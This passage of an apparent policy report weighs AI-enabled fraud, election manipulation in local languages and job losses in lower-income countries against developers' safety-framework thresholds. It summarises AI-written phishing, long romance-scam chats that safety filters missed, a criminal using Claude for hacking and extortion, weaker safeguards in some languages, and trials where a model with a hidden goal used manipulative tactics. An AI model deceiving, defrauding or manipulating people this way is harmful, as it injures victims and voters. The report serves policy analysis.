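Average losses can understate the harm that smaller thefts do to individual victims. Kenya's losses come to about $31 for each fraudulent SIM card, or five days of average output per person, but most of the cards probably yielded nothing, which would make the losses from the others larger. A family that keeps its savings in a mobile wallet can lose them all. Loan scammers in Côte d'Ivoire target people already short of money. The operators of unlicensed apps collect borrowers' personal data, charge abusive interest and threaten to shame them in public.

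#### The people who run the scams

Many of the people sending the messages are victims too. Gangs lure them abroad with fake job offers, hold them in guarded compounds and force them to defraud strangers online. *A Wicked Problem* (2026), a report by the UN human rights office (OHCHR), documents torture, sexual violence, debt bondage and the sale of workers between compounds. Its researchers interviewed 19 survivors from ten countries, including Bangladesh, India, Myanmar and Zimbabwe, and drew on the accounts of about 45 more. These interviews are strong evidence of what happens inside the compounds, but they can't be used to estimate how many people are held there.

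OHCHR relies on outside estimates that at least 300,000 people from 66 countries are involved. It adds that traffickers deceived most of the workforce about the job or its conditions. Lucente (2026), in *The Crime & Justice Quarterly*, published by the UN's crime research institute, at one point describes all 300,000 people as trafficked and forced to work, which goes beyond OHCHR's evidence. By late 2025, INTERPOL had identified trafficked workers of nearly 80 nationalities.

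Estimates of the compounds' earnings are also uncertain. OHCHR cites $43.8 billion a year for the Mekong region. Spread over 300,000 workers, that is about $146,000 a year each, or $400 a day. If a typical worker brought in only $200 a day, the total would be about $22 billion.

In the countries that host the compounds, the main damage may be to institutions. Cambodia's GDP is about $46 billion, and McPherson, of Reuters, notes that UNODC's loss estimate exceeds the GDP of several countries in the region. Criminals with that much money can buy protection. OHCHR reports that some officials collude with the operations, and that some operations resume or move soon after police raids. A threshold based on the money a country loses would miss this harm, because much of the stolen money flows into the host country.

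### How much AI adds

#### Controlled trials

Researchers have shown that AI can do the main tasks in a scam at least as well as people can. Heiding and colleagues (2024) sent phishing emails to 101 volunteers. Only 12% of those who received generic spam clicked the link, compared with 54% of those who received emails that human experts had tailored to them. The rate was also 54% for emails that an AI system had researched and written by itself.

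Long conversations matter more for romance and investment scams. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel et al., 2025) describes a small trial in which volunteers exchanged messages for a week without knowing whether they were talking to a person or an AI agent. At the end, 46% did what the AI asked, compared with 18% for the human operators. The researchers also interviewed 145 scam industry insiders and concluded that 87% of the work is routine conversation that AI could take over.

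Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real speaker 80% of the time, though fakes that combine video, audio and text seem easier to spot. According to INTERPOL, criminals can now make a convincing voice clone from ten seconds of audio.

The volunteers in these trials did not lose money. Clicking a link is an early step in a fraud, after which the victim may grow suspicious or a bank may stop the payment. Trials in English with volunteers in rich countries are also weak evidence about the risk to a mobile money user in Kampala, who may have less experience of phishing but may also receive messages in a language the model writes badly.

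#### Police data

INTERPOL (2026) announced in August that AI was enabling 55% of reported cybercrimes in Africa. In the announcement, it did not define "enabling" or explain how police forces identified it. The 55% could therefore include both a gang that translated one message with a chatbot and one that automated a whole campaign. INTERPOL also attributes the rise in African losses mainly to AI-assisted scams and stolen passwords, but if that rise largely reflects two police operations, there may be much less growth to attribute to AI.

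Another widely repeated figure is that AI makes fraud 4.5 times more profitable. INTERPOL took it from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments. Chainalysis found that scams whose operators had paid sellers of AI tools took in an average of $3.2 million, compared with $719,000 for other scams. These figures leave out the criminals' costs, so they don't measure profit. More importantly, big gangs can afford more tools of every kind, and they would probably have stolen more than small gangs even if neither had used AI. The comparison also covers only scams that use cryptocurrency.

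Incident databases can attribute all scam losses to AI, an error that is easy to miss. OECD's *AI-Driven Scam Gangs Cause $88 Billion in Losses Across Asia-Pacific* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, attributes all of UNODC's lower estimate to AI-enabled scams. An AI system wrote the entry's summary. UNODC had documented criminals' use of deepfakes and automated fraud, but its total covers scams in general. Bengio and colleagues warn that most evidence on harm from fake content comes from incident databases, including this one.

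Lucente concludes that there is no systematic, comparable evidence on how widely criminals use AI or how much it helps them. Police forces do not record AI use consistently, so striking individual cases shape policy.

#### What developers see

AI companies can observe how criminals use their models until the companies close the accounts. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that it had banned scam networks apparently based in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. It said that criminals were mostly adding AI to old methods to work faster, and estimated that people use ChatGPT to check for scams up to three times as often as scammers use it to commit them. That ratio is encouraging, but it doesn't measure the number of scams or the money stolen. OpenAI also cannot see what criminals do with other companies' models, and it has an interest in the result.

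INTERPOL says that "agentic" AI, which carries out long tasks with little supervision, can plan and run an entire fraud. Its example is a case that Anthropic published in August 2025, in which a criminal used Claude to break into at least 17 organisations, steal data and set ransom demands. This serious case involved hacking and extortion, so it would fit more naturally under a threshold for cyberattack than one for fraud.

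#### A range for AI's share

Two numbers would be enough for a rough estimate of the losses that AI adds:

added loss = total loss × share taken by scams that use AI × (1 − 1/multiplier)

The multiplier is the amount a scam takes with AI divided by the amount it would have taken without AI. If a gang steals $450 with AI and would have stolen $100 without it, the multiplier is 4.5 and AI accounts for $350 of the $450.

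The most alarming published figures can replace the two missing numbers. If scams that use AI take 55% of the $442 billion lost to scams worldwide each year, and AI multiplies their takings by 4.5, AI adds $189 billion a year. If AI raises their takings by only 10%, it adds $22 billion. The estimate depends heavily on these assumptions, and neither published figure measures the number it replaces. INTERPOL's 55% is a share of reported crimes in Africa, and the 4.5 comes from a Chainalysis comparison that does not isolate the effect of AI.

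### What companies and governments do about it

None of the current frameworks from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind has a threshold for fraud. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced the company's selection criteria and dropped persuasion, the category closest to fraud, but did not mention fraud itself. Google DeepMind's harmful manipulation category might cover some kinds of mass deception, but DeepMind did not design it around theft.

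California's SB 53 comes closer to covering fraud. The crimes it covers when a model acts without meaningful human oversight include "theft by false pretense", a legal term for fraud. An AI agent that defrauds people by itself could qualify, but a criminal who uses a chatbot to write messages would not. Thousands of unrelated scams would also probably not count as the single incident the law requires.

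Outside their frameworks, the companies ban fraud in their usage policies, look for suspicious patterns of use and close accounts. They can also hold a product back. In March 2024, citing the risk of misuse, OpenAI gave only a small group of partners access to a tool that could copy a voice from a 15-second recording. It did this without relying on a capability threshold, and nothing in its framework required it.

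Refusals work poorly against romance scams because most of the messages are innocent. A scammer asks about someone's day for several weeks before mentioning an investment. Gressel and colleagues ran such conversations through popular safety filters, which caught none of them. An AI company has a better chance of noticing one account that holds hundreds of affectionate conversations at once. Criminals can avoid this detection by running an open-weight model on their own computers, and online markets already sell them chatbots for grooming victims.

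Among government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute has gone furthest in treating fraud as an AI safety problem. Its research agenda includes criminal misuse, and in 2025 it set up a team on the subject with the Home Office. The British government named fraud, alongside weapons and cyberattacks, among the risks the institute should study. The institute gives advice and tests models, but it cannot stop a release.

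Police and regulators work on the crime itself. In March, INTERPOL (2026) launched a task force against the people behind scam centres, along with guidelines for governments that want to set up national anti-scam centres. It also runs a system for stopping suspicious payments, which received more than 1,000 requests a year in 2024 and 2025. Its four recent operations against cybercrime in Africa led to more than 1,500 arrests and recovered over $100 million, about 2% of Serianu's estimate for a single year. Prevention can be cheaper. Tanzania reported 19% fewer mobile fraud attempts after it enforced stricter SIM registration.

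Governments have started to rank fraud much higher than the frameworks do. Representatives of more than 124 countries attended a fraud summit in Vienna in March, where a British minister called fraud one of the defining security issues of the age, according to Wilson Center's *A Turning Point in Vienna*. A government can treat fraud as a top priority without wanting AI developers to withhold models over it, and the measures INTERPOL announced at the summit were for police and national authorities.

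### Fraud against the two bars

| OpenAI's criterion | Does AI-enabled fraud meet it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes | In trials, AI has written the messages, held the conversations and copied the voices |
| Measurable | Partly | A developer can test how many people a model deceives, but not how much money they would lose |
| Severe | Not quite, even on the most alarming assumptions | AI adds perhaps $22 billion to $189 billion a year, against a bar of at least $200 billion |
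| Net new | Probably not yet | Gangs already commit the same frauds on a huge scale with forced labour |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | No | Losses build up over months, and banks and phone companies can respond |

Whether mass-scale fraud counts as severe enough depends heavily on whose threshold a company uses. Even the low estimate of $22 billion would meet the Frontier Model Forum's example of tens of billions of dollars and exceed the lower of Karnofsky's two figures, $10 billion. Conditions in the compounds may well meet OpenAI's alternative threshold of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, but traffickers were already filling the compounds in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so AI did not create that harm.

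After severity, the net-new test is the hardest to judge for fraud. OpenAI decides whether an outcome is new partly by who causes it and at what cost, so the result depends on how the fraud is described. "Criminals steal tens of billions through online scams" fails the test, because they did so before. "Five people with no staff hold a million convincing conversations in Hausa, Bengali and Portuguese" would probably pass, since nobody could have done that with the tools of 2021. The trial by Gressel and colleagues suggests that the technology for such an operation exists or soon will. Automation might also reduce the gangs' need for captive workers, or let them add AI to their existing workforce.

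Fraud fails the suddenness test more clearly. A victim feels the loss at once, but the total becomes severe only after many thefts, and Tanzania's experience suggests that countermeasures can work in the meantime. This judgement is more reliable for a country with a well-staffed bank regulator than for one without. To overturn it, a critic would have to describe a fraud that could do most of its damage before anyone reacted, such as a coordinated attack on every mobile wallet in a country over one weekend.

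The result is less ambiguous under Ireri and colleagues' threshold of 5% of GDP. Reported losses would have to grow about 40-fold in Singapore, 50-fold in the UK and 70-fold in India to reach it. Even if victims reported only a tenth of what they lost, all three countries would fall well short. Kenya's threshold is $6.5 billion, more than Serianu's estimate for all cybercrime in Africa. The Zambian scheme came closest. If all its victims had lived in Zambia, their $300 million in losses would have been almost a quarter of that country's threshold of roughly $1.3 billion. The scheme would still have failed the proposal's other condition, that the harm could not have happened without frontier AI, because people sold fake investments long before computers existed.

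## Election manipulation in local languages

OpenAI has never had a threshold for fraud, but it had one for election manipulation from December 2023 until April 2025, as part of its persuasion category. It dropped the category when it adopted its five selection criteria. Five months later, Google DeepMind added a similar category to its framework. Both companies drew on much the same research, almost all of it from rich countries.

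### How persuasion left OpenAI's list

In 2023, OpenAI worried mainly that AI would make persuasion much easier to produce. Strong persuasion, such as a one-to-one conversation with each voter or a highly polished podcast, is rare because it takes a lot of human effort. A model could produce anything up to its own level of skill with almost no human effort. OpenAI therefore ranked models by the level of human persuasion they could match.

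| Level | What the model's content can do | OpenAI's reason for the level |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Persuade as well as a low-quality article | Such articles are common and have little effect |
| Medium | Match typical human writing, such as a newspaper opinion piece, or a conversation with an average person | The effect is like hiring a large, cheap and moderately skilled workforce |
| High | Match a "country-wide change agent" | It could dramatically affect elections |
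| Critical | "Convince almost anyone" to act on a belief "that goes against their natural interest" | It would be a powerful weapon for controlling states and interfering with democracy |

OpenAI did not explain who would count as a country-wide change agent, or in which country. It rated GPT-4o, its main model of 2024, as Medium for persuasion, so the next level up would have blocked a release until safeguards lowered the risk.

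OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework entirely, though it kept nuclear weapons as a Research Category. It wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", but did not say which criterion they failed. It said it would rely on its usage policy, misuse investigations and Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave. It also mentioned its support for laws in Florida and California on labelling the origin of AI content, but these would do little for voters in Dhaka.

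Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported for Fortune that experts disagreed about the change. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that helps people spot AI fakes, called the downgrade a mistake because models were becoming more persuasive. Miranda Bogen, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, worried that companies might drop risks just as their systems came close to posing them. A safety researcher from outside OpenAI, who asked not to be named, defended the decision, saying that persuasion is hard to test before release and much more ambiguous than helping someone build a weapon.

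Courtney Radsch, a technology policy researcher, made the objection that matters most for lower-income countries. She said OpenAI had ignored context, since persuasion may be far more dangerous to children, people who know little about AI and people living under authoritarian governments. A single global threshold cannot reflect those differences, so her criticism applies to both the 2023 thresholds and their removal.

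The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that only the suddenness test could explain the exclusion. Mowshowitz accepted that a company may not need a threshold for harms that people can repair later, but argued that the harm from persuasion might not be repairable, because people who have been persuaded see nothing to repair. The argument is strong for a model at the old Critical level. It is weaker for an ordinary election, where the losing side, journalists and courts would remain unconvinced and voters would get another chance in a few years. It becomes stronger again if the winner can take over the courts and the electoral commission before the next vote.

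### Google DeepMind's threshold

Google DeepMind announced in September 2025 that it would add a threshold for harmful manipulation (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*), and it kept the threshold in the current version of its framework, from April 2026. A model reaches the threshold if, by interacting with people, it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts that the company has identified, and if this is reasonably likely to cause additional harm "at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI. The company does not list the contexts or put a number on "severe", and it calls the threshold exploratory.

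The condition about interactions narrows the threshold a great deal. The threshold covers a voter who argues with a chatbot, but apparently not one who watches a fake video that somebody else made with AI.

Google DeepMind and OpenAI agree about this risk more than their lists suggest. Google DeepMind justifies lighter security for the model's weights by saying that manipulation would do damage relatively slowly and that society can defend itself. Under OpenAI's suddenness test, the same points justify leaving the risk out altogether. OpenAI still lists election interference under harmful manipulation in its Frontier Governance Framework, but without a capability tier.

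### What the persuasion experiments found

The largest experiments took place in Britain. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, had 76,977 people talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The UK AI Security Institute carried out the work with four universities, according to AISI's *How do AI models persuade?*

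The most persuasive set-up in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* moved opinions by 15.9 percentage points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at the start. Between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later. The models persuaded people mainly by filling their answers with factual claims, about 30% of which were inaccurate in the most persuasive set-up. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average.

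Training a model specifically to persuade had a much larger effect than tailoring its messages, and it made a small open-weight model about as persuasive as GPT-4o. A political party could therefore get a persuasive system without using a frontier model.

Lin and colleagues (2025) tested how well chatbots persuade voters about real candidates. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) summarises the American part of the study, in which a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale in about six minutes. Roughly a third of that effect lasted more than a month. In Canada and Poland, the chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points.

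Only the third of these large studies included a lower-income country. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the United States and India. Some participants discussed public policy, investments or food supplements with the model, while a control group read cards arguing for one side. In the policy experiments, the researchers assigned each person an issue from their own country, such as replacing India's farm subsidies with cash payments.

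Among people who began on the other side of a policy question, 31% switched after reading the cards. The figure was 46% after talking to a model with a hidden goal, and 49% when the researchers also told the model to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear. The model used those tactics in 30% of its answers when told to and in 9% when not, but the difference in persuasion was not statistically significant. People who talked to the model were also more willing to sign a petition, though not significantly more willing to donate part of their bonus.

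| Experiment | Countries | Participants | Largest effects reported | What remained after a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | UK | 76,977 | 15.9 points on average | 36–42% |
| Lin and colleagues | United States, Canada, Poland | About 6,000 | 3.9 points in the US, about 10 in Canada and Poland | About a third, in the US |
| Akbulut and colleagues | UK, United States, India | 10,101 | 49% of opponents switched sides, against 31% who read cards | Not measured |

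Of the roughly 93,000 participants in these three studies, 2,762, or about 3%, were from India. The researchers recruited them through online work platforms, and the published Indian materials are in English. In the 2011 census, only about a tenth of Indians said they could speak English. Most of India's voters could not have taken part in the studies.

In 22 of 24 comparisons, Indian participants changed their beliefs or acted at different rates from participants in the UK or the United States. They were more willing to sign petitions and donate money, even though their existing policy views strengthened less. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that results from one region may not apply to another. But the comparisons combined people who talked to the model with people who only read cards, and the policies differed between countries. They show that Indian participants responded differently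 to the whole exercise, but they are weaker evidence that the AI itself was more or less persuasive in India.

All of these participants had agreed to take part, and the Oxford Internet Institute's *Oxford researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions* cautions that few people may be willing to hold long, demanding political conversations in ordinary life. The title of *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) suggests that models have passed OpenAI's old Medium level, which required only the skill of an average person. OpenAI never defined the High level precisely enough to tell whether any model has reached it.

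### What happened in elections

Politicians in lower-income countries have used AI openly and on a large scale. Before Indonesia's February 2024 presidential election, Prabowo Subianto, a former general accused of human rights abuses, softened his image with an AI-generated cartoon of himself with chubby cheeks. Golkar, a party that supported him, circulated a fake video in which Suharto, the dictator who died in 2008, asked people to vote for its candidates.

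Indonesia's election was also a test of the kind of usage policy that OpenAI now relies on. The maker of a campaign app built on OpenAI's models told Reuters that about 700 legislative candidates were using it to prepare speeches and local strategies. At the time, OpenAI banned the use of its products for political campaigning. A ban is only useful if the company notices when people break it, and a journalist seems to have found the app before OpenAI did.

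Before India's general election that spring, campaigns made more than 50 million phone calls with cloned voices in two months, WIRED reported. Many of the calls used the voices of politicians who had agreed to the cloning so that they could greet voters by name or speak to them in another language. Such calls may be annoying but are not necessarily deceptive. Other uses were clearly deceptive, such as fake videos of two Bollywood actors criticising Prime Minister Narendra Modi.

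OpenAI's monitoring worked better in India. In May 2024 the company reported that Stoic, an Israeli firm, had used OpenAI's models to write comments attacking India's ruling party. The company said it had disrupted the activity within 24 hours and that few real people had engaged with it.

On the day of Bangladesh's January 2024 election, fake videos showed two independent candidates announcing their withdrawal. One of them, Abdullah Nahid Nigar, won her seat anyway. The other lost, though not necessarily because of the video. The main opposition party's boycott probably affected the overall result far more than any video did.

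Brazil's electoral court banned deepfakes from campaigns in February 2024, before that year's local elections, and candidates who use them can lose their seats. There is no comparable evidence from Kenya yet, because its last general election was in August 2022, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the next is due in August 2027.

#### Whether AI changed votes

There is no good evidence that AI changed the result of any of these elections. Prabowo won almost 59% of the vote, but he had led the polls for months and his running mate was the outgoing president's son. To isolate the cartoon's effect, researchers would need to compare voters who saw it with similar voters who never did.

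AI content also seems to have made up a small share of what voters saw. Garimella and Chauchard (2024) collected about 2,000 widely forwarded WhatsApp messages from users in Uttar Pradesh, India, and found that about 1% contained AI-generated material. They gathered the messages several months before the election, so the share may have grown. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around major elections in 2024, including those in India, Indonesia, Bangladesh and Brazil. Meta has an interest in a low figure, and fact-checkers probably miss more in languages that few of them speak.

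Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) examined 78 political uses of AI in elections around the world and found no intent to deceive in half of them. They argued that people could have produced the deceptive content in most of the other cases cheaply without AI, for example by editing a real video.

The experiments can give a rough idea of what a chatbot would need to do to swing a close election:

votes switched = opposing voters reached × share persuaded × share still persuaded on election day

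William Ruto won Kenya's presidency in 2022 by about 233,000 votes, so his opponent would have finished ahead if 117,000 of Ruto's voters had switched sides. Suppose a conversation persuades one opposing voter in ten, in line with the Canadian and Polish results, and a third of those persuaded remain so a month later. A campaign would then have to talk to 3.5 million of Ruto's voters, almost half of them, if it did so a month before the election, or 1.2 million if it did so the day before.

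Either number would be hard to reach through chatbots that voters choose to use. Bengio and colleagues consider 10% the upper end of likely AI use in much of Africa. If 10% of Ruto's voters used AI, a chatbot that talked to all of them on the last day would switch about 72,000 votes, too few to change who came first. But a campaign could reach many more people with automated phone calls, and the votes that decide a Kenyan election are not always spread evenly across the country. The calculation treats a change in what people tell researchers as a change in how they vote, which probably overstates the effect.

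### How safeguards hold up across languages

Government AI institutes have tested whether models are equally safe in different languages. In a joint exercise published in June 2025, Singapore's institute led a group that included Kenya, Japan, France and the UK. The group tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Swahili, Telugu, Farsi and Malay, using more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. Safeguards were weaker in some languages than in others, and the size of the difference depended on the type of harm.

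The exercise covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get round a model's refusals, but not election manipulation. Kenya's electoral commission therefore cannot use even the best international evidence on safeguards in Swahili to determine whether a model would refuse to write false voting instructions.

The institutes also compared human reviewers with AI models that graded the answers, and found the AI graders less reliable in some languages. Developers increasingly use models to grade other models because human review is slow and expensive. Akbulut and colleagues used a model to count manipulative tactics, and would have to recheck its accuracy before using it on conversations in Hindi or Bengali.

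Ability seems to vary less than safety in the largest languages. OpenAI had translators convert a general knowledge exam into 14 languages and gave it to o1, a model it released in December 2024. These were the scores in English and in six languages spoken in lower-income countries:

| Language | Score |
|---|---|
| English | 92% |
| Portuguese | 90% |
| Indonesian | 89% |
| Hindi | 88% |
| Bengali | 87% |
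| Swahili | 85% |
| Yoruba | 75% |

An exam does not measure persuasion, and later models have probably narrowed the gaps between languages. Still, a model that scores almost as well in Indonesian as in English can probably argue almost as well in Indonesian. Voters in Indonesia may then face most of the persuasive ability that a developer measured in English, with weaker safeguards. In Yoruba and hundreds of smaller languages, however, models' poor writing might limit the danger for a while.

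### Manipulation against the five criteria

| OpenAI's criterion | Does AI-enabled election manipulation meet it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes | Models change opinions in experiments, and campaigns already use them |
| Measurable | Partly | A developer can measure changes in volunteers' opinions, but not in votes |
| Severe | Only if it leads to violence or economic collapse | OpenAI counts deaths, grave injuries and money |
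| Net new | Depends on the description | Fake videos and false rumours are old, but private conversations with millions of voters are not |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Usually not | Courts can order a new election, and voters can remove a government later |

If a foreign government used AI to choose Bangladesh's next prime minister and nobody died, the harm might not meet OpenAI's severity criterion, because its definition of severe harm doesn't include the loss of a fair election. The same manipulation would count if it set off enough violence. After Kenya's disputed election in December 2007, more than 1,100 people were killed and about 3,500 injured, which might meet OpenAI's threshold if the injuries were grave.

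Kenya's violence also shows why the net-new test is hard to pass. Politicians and broadcasters stirred up hatred through local-language radio and text messages 15 years before ChatGPT. A model that wrote similar messages today would add speed and volume to an existing method. A system that argued privately with every voter in Kikuyu, Luo or Kalenjin would be new, since no campaign in 2021 could have hired enough people to do it.

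OpenAI's reasoning about suddenness is fairly sound for countries with independent courts. Kenya's Supreme Court annulled the 2017 presidential election, and judges in Malawi annulled one in 2020, after which the opposition won the new vote. Both rulings concerned how officials had run the election. A court would find it much harder to decide that voters had been talked into the wrong choice, and in many countries judges would not dare to rule against the winner. The remedy OpenAI relies on to leave election manipulation off its list is therefore least available where manipulation would do the most damage.

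OpenAI applied its criteria consistently enough when it removed persuasion from its framework, but the criteria leave out most of what people fear from election manipulation. Restoring the 2023 threshold would not fix this by itself, because most documented cases involve fake videos, cloned voices and campaign material, which campaigns can make with ordinary tools. A test of how well a chatbot argues would not detect them.

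Testing a threshold only in English would probably detect a large jump in a model's general ability to persuade, because that ability is likely to carry over to Hindi, Indonesian or Portuguese. It would not show whether the model's safeguards also carry over, or whether voters elsewhere respond in the same way as British and American volunteers, and the release decision depends on both. Google DeepMind's study suggests that testing for these would be affordable. It used about 900 Indian participants for each subject, with a bonus of ₹180 in the policy experiment, so bonuses for a similar policy experiment in Bengali or Swahili would cost roughly $2,000, on top of basic pay, translation and staff.

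## Labour displacement

A business that replaces its call centre with a chatbot is using the product as its developer intended, unlike fraudsters and political operatives, who misuse AI. Refusals and account bans therefore do not prevent job losses. To prevent them, a developer would have to withhold or restrict something its customers have good reason to buy.

The current frameworks from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have no threshold for job losses. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) argues that AI safety should include protecting human labour. *The Human Utility Factor* (2026) argues more specifically that no company or government framework sets an enforceable numerical limit on AI's total effect on an economy. A system could pass every check under the EU's AI Act and still add to inequality and shrink the tax revenue that pays for welfare. But that damage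 would come from thousands of businesses using many different models, while a release decision concerns one developer's model.

### What exposure figures measure

Most estimates for poorer countries measure exposure, meaning how far AI could technically do or help with the tasks in a job. They do not predict how many people will lose their jobs.

*Disruption without Dividend?* (Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, 2026), an International Labour Organization (ILO) paper, uses an index built from nearly 30,000 tasks in Poland's official list of occupations. The index's creators scored the tasks using a survey of 1,640 workers, expert checks and AI modelling. A job is at high risk of automation if AI could do nearly all its tasks. If AI could do only some of them, the worker is more likely to keep the job and get more done, which economists call augmentation.

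Rich countries have higher exposure mainly because more of their people work in offices, where the risk of automation is greatest. The share of jobs that AI could augment varies much less. The World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026), which summarises the bank's latest World Development Report, describes the same pattern. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) produced higher figures in 2024, but it used a different index, so they are not directly comparable with the others.

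| Estimate | High-income or advanced | Middle-income or emerging | Low-income |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILO, 2025: jobs with some exposure | 34% | 20–25% | 11% |
| Gmyrek and colleagues, 2026: jobs with some exposure | About 32% | Not given here | About 15% |
| IMF, 2024: exposed jobs | 60% | 40% | 26% |
| World Bank, 2026: jobs at risk of automation | 14.2% | 4.5% (with low-income) | 4.5% (with middle-income) |
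| World Bank, 2026: jobs AI could make more productive | 18.7% | 16.2% (with low-income) | 16.2% (with middle-income) |

The usual method probably overstates exposure to generative AI in poorer countries, because it assumes that an accountant in Dhaka does the same tasks as one in Warsaw. Gmyrek and colleagues used skills surveys and found that workers in developing countries do far fewer non-routine analytical tasks, which generative AI affects most, even when they have the same job title.

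### Outsourced services

Averages can hide large risks in countries that sell office work abroad. The Philippine outsourcing sector includes call centres, back-office work and IT services. It ended 2025 with 1.9 million workers and about $40 billion in exports, and accounts for more than 8% of the country's GDP, the Inquirer reported. Contact centres provided 89% of the sector's jobs in 2024, according to AMRO, an organisation that monitors East Asian economies.

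An IMF spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that AI could replace 14% of the Philippine workforce. That would be roughly 7 million people, more than three times the number who work in outsourcing, so the estimate must include many other jobs.

So far the sector has kept growing. Call centre employment rose every year from 2016 to 2025 and nearly doubled, according to the economist Torsten Slok, as reported by Fortune. Contact centres added more than 60,000 jobs in 2025, an increase of 4%, and their trade association expects another 2.8% in 2026, according to Newsbytes.PH (2026). In an industry survey published in late 2024, 56% of companies were integrating AI but only about 8% had cut staff.

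In July 2026 the sector's main trade association, IBPAP, lowered its 2028 employment target from 2.5 million workers to between 1.85 million and 2.14 million, and cut its revenue target from $59 billion to between $43.3 billion and $50.5 billion. BusinessWorld's *AI, global competition force Philippines’ IT-BPM industry to cut targets* (2026) reports that IBPAP blamed competition from other countries as well as AI. At the bottom of the new range, the sector would employ slightly fewer people in 2028 than it did in 2025.

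Revenue is also growing faster than employment. Across the sector in 2023, revenue rose 9.2% and employment 8.2%, according to Nearshore Americas. In contact centres in 2025, revenue rose 6.9% and employment 4%. Companies may be using AI to handle more work with fewer recruits, although higher prices could explain part of the difference.

India also shows signs of strain. Its largest outsourcing company, Tata Consultancy Services, announced in July 2025 that it would cut about 12,000 jobs, or 2% of its workforce. Its chief executive blamed a mismatch of skills and denied that AI had made the workers unnecessary. Companies have reasons both to exaggerate AI's role in job cuts and to play it down, so announcements like this are weak evidence either way.

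Rich countries have better employment data, but the findings are mixed. Bengio and colleagues describe national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no link between AI and total employment. But a 2025 study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, cited by Gmyrek and colleagues, found that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by about 13% relative to their less exposed peers. If Manila followed the same pattern, the first sign would be fewer openings for young people, and there might be no mass redundancies to report.

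### Why poorer countries could fare worse, or better

A country's slow adoption of AI does not protect its exports, because the customers are abroad. A Filipino call centre can lose its contract when an American bank automates, even if few people in the Philippines use AI. Bengio and colleagues warn that cheaper automation in rich countries could reduce their reasons to send work overseas. That would threaten a route to growth that has worked for the Philippines, whose exports of digitally delivered services rose from $4.2 billion in 2005 to $29.4 billion in 2023, according to the Manila Bulletin's *AI threatens call center jobs despite Philippines' global success* (2025).

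The losses may also come before the gains. Even in low-income countries, people whose jobs AI could automate usually have internet access because they work in offices, while many of the people AI could help don't have it. An earlier study by Gmyrek and colleagues found that in Latin America and the Caribbean, nearly half the jobs that could benefit from augmentation lacked the basic digital technology needed. The jobs at risk are also some of the best available, and clerical work helped many women in today's rich countries enter the workforce. If AI takes over that work first, women in poorer countries may never get the same opportunity.

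People who lose these jobs often have little financial support. The ILO estimated in 2024 that 9.7% of people in low-income countries had at least one form of social protection, compared with 85.9% in high-income countries. In the Philippines, unemployment insurance pays half of a worker's insured salary for at most two months.

The direct effect on most workers in lower-income countries, however, will probably be milder than in rich countries. The World Bank's *AI’s impact on jobs may be smaller in developing countries* explains that more of them farm, build or sell goods in person, and that many lack reliable electricity or internet access. Demombynes, Langbein and Weber report in *From predictions to practice* that people in middle-income countries use AI only about a quarter as much as people in high-income ones. Low wages also give local employers less reason to automate. The danger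 is greatest for a relatively small group of office workers, especially those with foreign customers.

### A slow loss in the Philippines

Suppose that foreign clients cut their spending on Philippine outsourcing by 10% a year, starting from $40 billion. Jobs fall at the same rate, and the rest of the economy stays at its present size. Suppose also that every dollar of revenue counts towards GDP, which is about $485 billion, and that nobody who loses a job finds other productive work. The annual loss after *n* years would be:

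annual loss = $40 billion × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

| Year | Sector revenue | Annual loss compared with 2025 | Share of GDP | Jobs lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $36.0 billion | $4.0 billion | 0.8% | 190,000 |
| 3 | $29.2 billion | $10.8 billion | 2.2% | 515,000 |
| 6 | $21.3 billion | $18.7 billion | 3.9% | 890,000 |
| 9 | $15.5 billion | $24.5 billion | 5.1% | 1.16 million |

This scenario is far more pessimistic than IBPAP's, whose lower estimate for 2028 is still above the sector's 2025 revenue. The result also depends heavily on what happens to the workers. If they found new jobs that produced half as much, even the sector's complete collapse would cost about $20 billion a year, or 4% of GDP. But former call centre workers would spend less in shops and on rent, and AMRO warns that disruption in the sector could affect growth, employment and consumption across the economy.

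By the ninth year, the Philippines would be losing more than 5% of its GDP annually, enough to meet the financial threshold that Ireri and colleagues propose. They would still not count this loss as a severe AI risk, because they require the harm to be sudden. They say long-term harms need a different method of assessment, which they do not attempt to provide.

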